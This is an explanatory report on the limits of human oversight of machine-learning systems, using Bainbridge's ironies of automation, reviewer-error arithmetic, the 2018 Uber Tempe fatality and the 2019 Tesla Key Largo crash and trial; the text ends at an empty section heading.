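# Human oversight of machine learning models in industry and self-driving cars, and the risks of acting on faulty models

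## What overseeing a machine learning model means, and why it is hard

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of specifying rule by rule. Companies use such models to steer cars, find cracks in metal parts, adjust the controls of chemical plants and decide what to pay for a house. The models make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person monitors a system's outputs, judges them and can intervene. Oversight matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage.

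### From an input to an output

A factory might use a model to inspect photographs of metal castings. To build it, engineers start with thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cracked" or "sound". The model is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time to reduce the total mismatch between the formula's answers and the labels, which is calculated by a "loss function". For each new photograph, the trained model returns a score for each label, perhaps 0.93 for "cracked" and 0.07 for "sound". The label with the higher score becomes the output, and 0.93 is its confidence score. Models that steer cars or value houses are trained in much the same way, but they return a steering angle or a price.

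The confidence score can be treated as a probability only if someone has checked that outputs scored 0.93 are right about 93% of the time, but people tend to read it as one anyway. After that check, a factory can use the score to accept everything above a chosen threshold and send the rest to an inspector. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends showing such scores to operators. However, the model computes the score from the same photograph and the same fitted numbers as the answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong can also make the score high.

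Some error always remains after training. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a model that fits its training data perfectly is not guaranteed to be accurate on new data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares two standards of performance. On ImageNet, a test in which models name the object in a photograph, an error rate of 5% is considered excellent. Established methods for safety-critical software allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because one misread image may not cause a system to fail, but the gap is so wide that the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it.

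### How models go wrong

The simplest failure is misclassification, such as passing a cracked casting (a miss) or rejecting a sound one (a false alarm). Engineers can trade one for the other by moving the threshold at which the model rejects a part. If it rejects parts at a lower estimated probability of a crack, it catches more cracks but also scraps more good parts. The choice of threshold also affects the people who work with the model. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites experiments in which false alarms harmed people's trust and performance more than misses did, though mostly on difficult detection tasks.

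Nobody can rely on a model for inputs unlike those in its training data, and it is hard to say which inputs those are. All photographs differ greatly from one another when compared pixel by pixel, and many projects train on data gathered for another purpose. Current methods also struggle to detect that an input is new. For example, a casting in an alloy that the training photographs never included still gets a label and a score. The system hands such cases over to a person only if engineers have built a mechanism for it, and the EDPS lists the expectation of an automatic handover among the false assumptions behind many oversight schemes. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at the energy company Equinor, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that industrial plants hold plenty of data on normal operation and very little on abnormal events.

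Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions move away from those in the training data. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, warn operators of critical infrastructure that a change in the production process can cause drift. A new supplier or a slowly clouding lens might also cause it. Each output may look normal, and the decline may show only in totals over days or weeks, so a person who judges outputs one at a time can easily miss it.

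Then there is repetition. A human inspector with a blind spot lets through bad parts on one shift, and a colleague on the next shift may well catch the same flaw. A company that installs one model on forty production lines, or in every car of a fleet, installs its blind spots everywhere at once. An error rate of 1% might then mean a hundred scattered mistakes, or it might mean the same mistake a hundred times in an afternoon, because the sun stood low over one city. (The reverse also holds: a correction, once engineers have found it, can reach every copy.)

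### Where the person stands

Practitioners distinguish two positions for the overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect, such as an inspector who confirms every rejected casting. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and can step in, such as an operator who supervises a model as it adjusts a furnace. If the inspector is absent, production has to wait, whereas the furnace model keeps running without its operator and any error takes effect. Requiring approval gives less protection, however, if the inspector approves everything by habit.

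Oversight also happens at different times. Before release, engineers test a model on data kept out of its training, decide where it may operate and set its thresholds. They have time to think, but they can test only for conditions they anticipate. Live supervision is the only stage at which a person can still prevent a particular harm, but it also allows the least time to act. After an event, reviewers study logs, complaints and accident reports. This is too late to help anyone harmed by the first error, but it is when drift and repeated errors tend to become visible.

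Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their framework, one layer of people corrects single outputs in real time, another watches aggregate performance and can retrain or redesign the system, and a third enforces rules and contracts. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that people must be assigned to and trained for. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective.

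People can add context that a model lacks. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street expects a child behind it, and a technician may know that a colleague replaced a sensor this morning, which the sensor's readings won't show. Someone with authority can stop the line when the figures look acceptable but something is clearly wrong, and someone can answer for the decision afterwards, which a program cannot. These abilities explain why organisations adopt human oversight so readily. Ringstad and colleagues think they adopt it too readily, and criticise proposals that treat people as the ultimate barrier and assume that meaningful control is possible. The EDPS adds that having a reviewer can discourage proper testing, because the organisation expects the reviewer to catch whatever the tests would have found.

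### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this difficulty, is much older than today's models. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants and flight decks. In her account, designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

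Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. They also lack knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process, but someone who must react at once to an alarm has no time to do this.

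She argued that monitoring is no easier, despite appearances. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, and somebody has to notice when they fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large for anyone to correct.

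Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer makes decisions faster, more precisely and using more factors than the operator can, the operator cannot verify them as they happen and can judge only whether they seem broadly acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

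The problem Bainbridge described is in one respect worse with machine learning. She had in mind computers that followed rules somebody had specified, whereas the rules inside a large learned model are not written down anywhere, and the National Academies consider it impossible at present to find a model's gaps by inspecting its internals. Her argument applies less to the many learned models that do perception, because an attentive person can often see at a glance that there is a lorry across the road. People overseeing these models are limited more by attention and time than by judgement. Bainbridge proposed regular spells of manual control, simulator training, and fully automatic protection wherever a failure unfolds within seconds. If such protection is not feasible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

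Later research named two of the habits she described. Automation complacency is reduced attention to a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it appears when people have several tasks at once, so that manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's advice, or the absence of a warning, over other evidence. An operator with this bias may shut down a healthy pump because the system flagged it, or ignore an odd noise because the system flagged nothing. Unlike complacency, automation bias can affect people who have seen the contrary evidence. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model to explain both in terms of attention.

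When a system is right nearly every time, turning to other work is a sensible use of attention rather than plain laziness, and each uneventful hour seems to confirm the choice. Parasuraman and Manzey call the result "learned carelessness".

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions under which a person overseeing a system can reduce risk. The overseer must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), control their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They consider all four necessary, though each comes in degrees. They do not list competence because it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to understand the situation and to use their powers well.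 For designing an actual job, more practical categories are information, time, competence, authority and motive.

Information has to reach the overseer in a usable form. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, which means picking out a meaningful cue against a noisy background. Monitoring can fail because the system never displays the cue, or because the overseer misses it on a crowded screen or misinterprets it.

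The time an overseer has for each decision is easy to calculate, but organisations often seem not to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many of them tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A person overseeing a self-driving car can have only a second or two. Sterz and colleagues observe that extreme time pressure takes away the ability to intervene as well as understanding, because a person cannot really use an override that is available only for an instant.

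A competent overseer understands both the task and how the particular model tends to fail. A good welder, for example, may know nothing about how glare affects an inspection camera. Overseers also need to maintain their skills. Four decades after Bainbridge described this problem, CISA and ASD's ACSC still warn plant operators that relying heavily on AI can erode the manual skills they will need when it fails.

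Overseers may have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. The EDPS cites Poland's employment offices, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but some local managers discouraged them from doing so or forbade it. A stop button that does not work leaves an overseer in a similar position. Such arrangements are in one way worse than having no overseer, because they make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, and everyone else may believe that the risk is under control. Overseers seem to sense when they lack real control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those who had one.

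A reviewer's motivation to check carefully depends heavily on what the employer rewards. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded volume and many notices went out without proper review. Dull work also reduces motivation. Accountability helps up to a point, because people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look harder. But if reviewers have to write an explanation only when they override the model, it is easier for them to accept a doubtful output.

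### The errors left after review

Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. The reviewer corrects 90 of the 100 errors but also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which adds 99 new errors. After review there are 109 errors, compared with 100 before.

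The result follows from how rare the model's errors are. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review reduces errors only if *f* is smaller than *ce*/(1 − *e*). With the figures above, that limit is about 0.91%, and the reviewer's 1% is just over it. If a worse model made 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, the same reviewer would leave 50 and add 95, reducing the total to 145. If the model improved until it made only 10 errors, the reviewer would leave 1 and add about 100, and so cause most of the remaining errors.

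Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. If all 100 of the model's errors are cracked castings it passed, and all 99 of the reviewer's are sound castings scrapped, then review saves money once a missed crack costs more than 1.1 times as much as a scrapped part. A missed crack in a brake component costs far more than that, so review is clearly worthwhile there, but it is not worthwhile for a model whose two kinds of mistake cost about the same.

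In the calculation so far, the reviewer is equally likely to catch every error. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 errors come from photographs in which glare hides the crack, and the reviewer works from the same photographs. The reviewer might catch 6 of those 60 and 36 of the other 40. That leaves 58 errors instead of 10, and with the 99 spoiled outputs, the total rises to 157.

| Illustrative case, 10,000 outputs | Model errors caught | Model errors left | Correct outputs spoiled | Total wrong |
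|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Review that spoils nothing | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Review that spoils 1% of correct outputs | 90 | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| The same, with glare hiding 60 of the cracks | 42 | 58 | 99 | 157 |

A safety estimate that multiplies the model's 1% error rate by the reviewer's 10% miss rate would predict 10 uncaught errors in both of the last two cases. The multiplication is valid only if the model and the reviewer fail independently, and they don't when both rely on the same photograph. Showing the reviewer the model's answer first can also link their errors, because the reviewer then tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues mention one remedy for this: having reviewers make up their own minds before they see the output. The glare in the photograph would still be a problem, so the reviewer also needs evidence from another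 source. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training plant staff to check a model's output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

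## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: one operator as the last safeguard

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated vehicle. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. The only person in it was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was on the loop while the software drove.

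The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and video of both the road and the operator. It published a second-by-second reconstruction of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car measured its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. Its software labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and predicted where the object would go next. The prediction was based partly on a goal associated with the label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. The prediction also used the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Without this history, the software could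 not work out speed or direction, because it had only a single position.

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's history and treated it as if it had just appeared. It also gave objects labelled "other" no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Both rules did harm in Tempe because the software kept changing its label for a woman walking beside a bicycle.

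| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car at 44 mph; operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
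| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency; one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

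Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane, but the software repeatedly discarded the earlier ones. Even when it classified her as a bicycle for about a second, starting 2.6 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a cyclist normally would. The car slowed slightly before the collision only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

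The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and that label alone might not have let it predict her path. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could have done so only by tracking her steadily under the same label. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing between junctions. Uber's training course had operators practise with motorised dummies. The company had prepared its operators for a hazard that its software was not designed to handle, which makes sense only if operators are a dependable safeguard.

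### One second without braking

When the software recognised an emergency at 1.2 seconds, it began a procedure called "action suppression". Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The procedure withheld braking for one second while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If braking at 7 m/s² could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked that hard. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. It never braked hard just to make a collision less severe.

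Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, which is dangerous in traffic. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking played a part in any of them. Reducing false alarms meant missing more real hazards, and Uber relied on the operator in the driving seat to deal with those. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in emergencies.

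But the car did not alert her when the suppression began. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. An operator watching the road would have had to recognise the emergency unaided, and one looking elsewhere would not have known that she needed to intervene.

The one-second delay had less effect on the impact speed because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, braking at once under that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. After the crash, Uber abolished action suppression and raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph. It could have avoided her by braking only if the software had detected the danger sooner.

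A factory-built Volvo XC90 of that year had a system that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, warned the driver of an imminent collision, and braked by itself if the driver did nothing. Uber had this system switch off whenever the self-driving software was active, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the Volvo's brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands from two systems. Uber solved both engineering problems within nine months of the crash by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

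Volvo simulated the crash with its own warning and braking system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking began at 1.4 seconds. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, re-created the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The car came with the kind of automatic protection that Bainbridge recommended for fast failures, but Uber relied on a person instead.

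### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

At 44 mph a car covers 19.7 m every second. If an alert driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the distance needed to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 19.7 × 1.5 + 19.7²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29.5 + 27.7 ≈ 57 m.

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 110 m away, nearly twice that distance.

Sensors can detect a pedestrian before a driver can see her, though. Radar and lidar send out their own signals and cover all directions at once, while a driver at night relies on street lamps and headlights and has to be looking in the right place. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still finishing a bend near an overpass. Drivers in a bend don't usually look beyond their own lane, and the NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg then. A fairer starting point is 3.9 seconds before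 impact, when the car came onto the straight about 74 m from the point of impact and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left. That leaves 17 m to spare, or a little under a second, to notice her.

On these assumptions the margin runs out about 3 seconds before impact. A driver who noticed Herzberg at that point could just have stopped, but one who noticed her at 2 seconds would have hit her at about 37 mph. (The assumptions are somewhat strict. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and slowing down might have been enough, as it was in Volvo's simulations.)

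Herzberg, in a dark coat, appears on the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the road at the same hour could see considerably further than the video shows. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is poor evidence of what a driver at 44 mph would have noticed, but it does make it hard to argue that the road was simply too dark. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

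### A safeguard that Uber seldom checked

Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, which is less than the reaction time assumed above. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, not counting stops, and for 34% of that time she had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she glanced down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

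Accounts differ on what Vasquez was doing, but in all of them she was looking away from the road. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the car's tablet computer, but its log contains no interaction at that time. The expert witness Marc Green writes in *Death By Uber 4* that she has also said she was using a messaging app for work.

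Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and had a camera in each car pointing at the operator, so it could have detected violations. Supervisors seldom looked at the footage, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Since occasional checks found that many, many more operators were probably doing the same. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had a clean disciplinary record. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

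Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one at the wheel watching the road and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made the note-taking simpler, and merged the two jobs so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator now had an occasional reason to look away from the road and no colleague to notice what she missed. A colleague's presence would also deter most people from watching television at the wheel. The change made Uber's rules harder to enforce as well, because the company relied on operators to report each other and they now worked alone.

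The NTSB regarded Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had no effective measures against it. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations filled that role despite lacking experience in safety management. Uber's rules required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one. Mark Harris reports in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* that Uber could not give investigators any records of when it had checked for phone use. He also reports that Arizona's committee for overseeing self-driving vehicles met only twice, and that the state collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

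### Settlement, sale and prosecution

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's permission to test there, and in May 2018 Uber closed the Tempe operation and laid Vasquez off. The company quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

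Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor whenever the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross between junctions. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, though its engineers already knew which situation they had to handle. In 2020 Uber announced that it would sell the whole division to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, for $4bn, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

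In September 2020, Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

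### Probable cause and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. They also included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement. But the NTSB also wrote that "humans are very poor at" monitoring an automated system for failures.

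Green thinks that this last statement undermines the finding of probable cause. He argues that nobody could stay focused on the same monotonous road for 73 laps, and that Uber set Vasquez up to fail. In his view, safety agencies tend to blame whoever had the last theoretical chance to prevent an accident, without asking how likely an ordinary person was to take it. He considers Uber and Herzberg the major causes, since both had more time and better opportunities to prevent the collision. He also believes that most drivers would have hit Herzberg even if they had been watching the road, because she wore dark clothes and approached from the side at a place where nobody expects pedestrians.

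Green's argument about vigilance is persuasive as a criticism of Uber, which made a person its main protection against a rare event despite the well-known limits of human vigilance. It is less convincing as a full defence of Vasquez. Vigilance experiments concern people who try to pay attention and gradually fail, whereas the television stream began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Green would reply that dozens of uneventful laps had taught Vasquez that looking away was safe. That may well be true, and it explains her behaviour, but the behaviour was still unreasonable because she knew the rule against phones.

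Green goes too far in concluding that the operator's looking away made no difference. The stopping distances are tight, but a driver who noticed Herzberg within a second of entering the straight could have stopped, and one who noticed a little later could still have slowed down before hitting her. If Green is right that even an attentive operator could not have prevented the crash, Uber's position is worse, because its main countermeasure would have failed however well the operator did her job.

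Madeleine Clare Elish opens *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) with the Tempe crash and describes how people in Vasquez's position can become "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, a person who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, but early news coverage still blamed the accident mainly on human error. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Press coverage also turned towards Vasquez once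 the video of her looking down was public.

She only partly fits the description. She had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, which is more control than Elish's term suggests, and she chose to look away. But she had no say when Uber designed the software, disconnected Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second operator, and without those decisions her inattention might not have killed anyone. Only she was convicted of a crime, while Uber settled with the family. Despite its wording on probable cause, the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. One went to Uber and the rest to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and the association of state motor vehicle administrators.

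## Tesla's driver assistance: the Key Largo crash, the 2025 verdict and the recalls

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Both steer and control the car's speed while the owner supervises, usually alone and without any training. Uber trained and paid its operator in Tempe to do much the same job of watching the road.

### How the car and the driver share the work

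SAE, the engineering society whose scale the industry uses, classes Autopilot as Level 2 automation. Autopilot's cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to watch the road, notice anything the car isn't handling, and brake or steer in time. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking are separate functions, meant as a last resort.

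The driver also decides where to use the system. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as certain roads or weather. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". The software did not enforce this, so drivers could turn on Autosteer on an ordinary two-lane road.

### How a car checks on its driver

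In the 2019 Model S, the monitoring system used a sensor to detect hands on the steering wheel by measuring torque, the slight twisting force that a resting hand applies. If the sensor detected too little torque for too long, the car displayed a message and then sounded chimes. A driver who did not respond to several chimes got a "strikeout", which locked them out of Autosteer. They could clear the lockout by stopping and shifting into Park, then back into Drive.

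Torque indicates very little about where a driver is looking. A driver with one hand on the wheel can avoid a warning while looking at the floor, and an attentive driver with a light grip can get one. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes, according to Digital Trends (2026). The camera measures attention better, although a driver can face the road and think about something else.

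According to Tesla's manual, camera monitoring also will not activate in poor lighting, when the lens is covered, or when sunglasses or a hat hides the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car. Owners have also reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

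After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Card Sound Road ended ahead of him at a T-junction. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the junction. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

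The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides accepted before trial. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 while Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. The next alert, also visual, came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off for no recorded reason. The car covered about 46 m in those 1.65 seconds, and McGee had been looking at the floor.

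He admitted that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 m), a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at 62 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the Tempe crash, the car needed about 96 m to stop, so an attentive driver would have had some 200 m to spare, compared with 17 m in Tempe.

Neither the collision warning nor the emergency brake activated, although both could work at speeds of up to 90 mph. Tesla's manual gave the warning's range as up to 525 feet (160 m), or nearly six seconds at the car's speed. Even a warning at half that distance would have let a distracted driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds slow to about 34 mph.

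McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back, and resumed Autopilot. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout and five chimes, and one more chime would have caused another strikeout. Tesla had all of this in its records but did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

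### Three alleged defects

Fortune (2025) reported that Benavides Leon's family and Angulo had sued McGee, who settled. Before the trial against Tesla began, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims against the company of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings.

Under Florida law, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use. It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using it made the product unsafe. The jury must judge the design by the state of the art when the company made the product. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) relied heavily on this state-of-the-art rule to answer three alleged defects.

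One was the lack of geofencing, which uses a car's location to block a feature outside suitable roads. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew Autosteer was unsuited to roads like Card Sound Road but let owners use it there. Tesla replied that of the more than 70 car models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6, whose system was designed for hands-free driving, used geofencing. Tesla's system followed lane markings instead of maps, and the company considered it a safety aid that drivers should have on other roads too.

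The plaintiffs also criticized the driver monitoring. Tesla answered that only four models on sale at the time had a camera to monitor the driver. It also said that sensors had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, which it offered as proof that he was driving the car himself. The sensor data is also good evidence against the monitoring system, because hands on the wheel were its only test of attention, and McGee passed it while feeling for a phone on the floor.

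The third alleged defect was the failure to warn or brake. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Tesla said these detections came from "shadow mode", software that processes live camera data to help engineers develop future features but has no control over the car. It argued that emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that extending it to objects off the road would have made cars brake for hazards that did not exist.

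Uber had made the same trade-off, and a needless stop can kill. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas had stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla has redacted its accounts of the crashes in the public reports, so outsiders cannot tell why the cars stopped.

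Tesla's argument about braking is more convincing than the plaintiffs'. The plaintiffs named no 2019 car that would have stopped, and one of their own experts, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the emergency brake should have activated. Their case on geofencing and monitoring is stronger, because other manufacturers already sold both technologies and Tesla had a record of 23 strikeouts by this driver.

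It is harder to show that either technology would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. But a driver who has to steer can't look away for long before the car drifts, which gives them a reason to look up that McGee did not have. Bloom ruled that McGee's admitted fault did not settle the matter, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause.

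### What McGee believed, and what Tesla had told drivers

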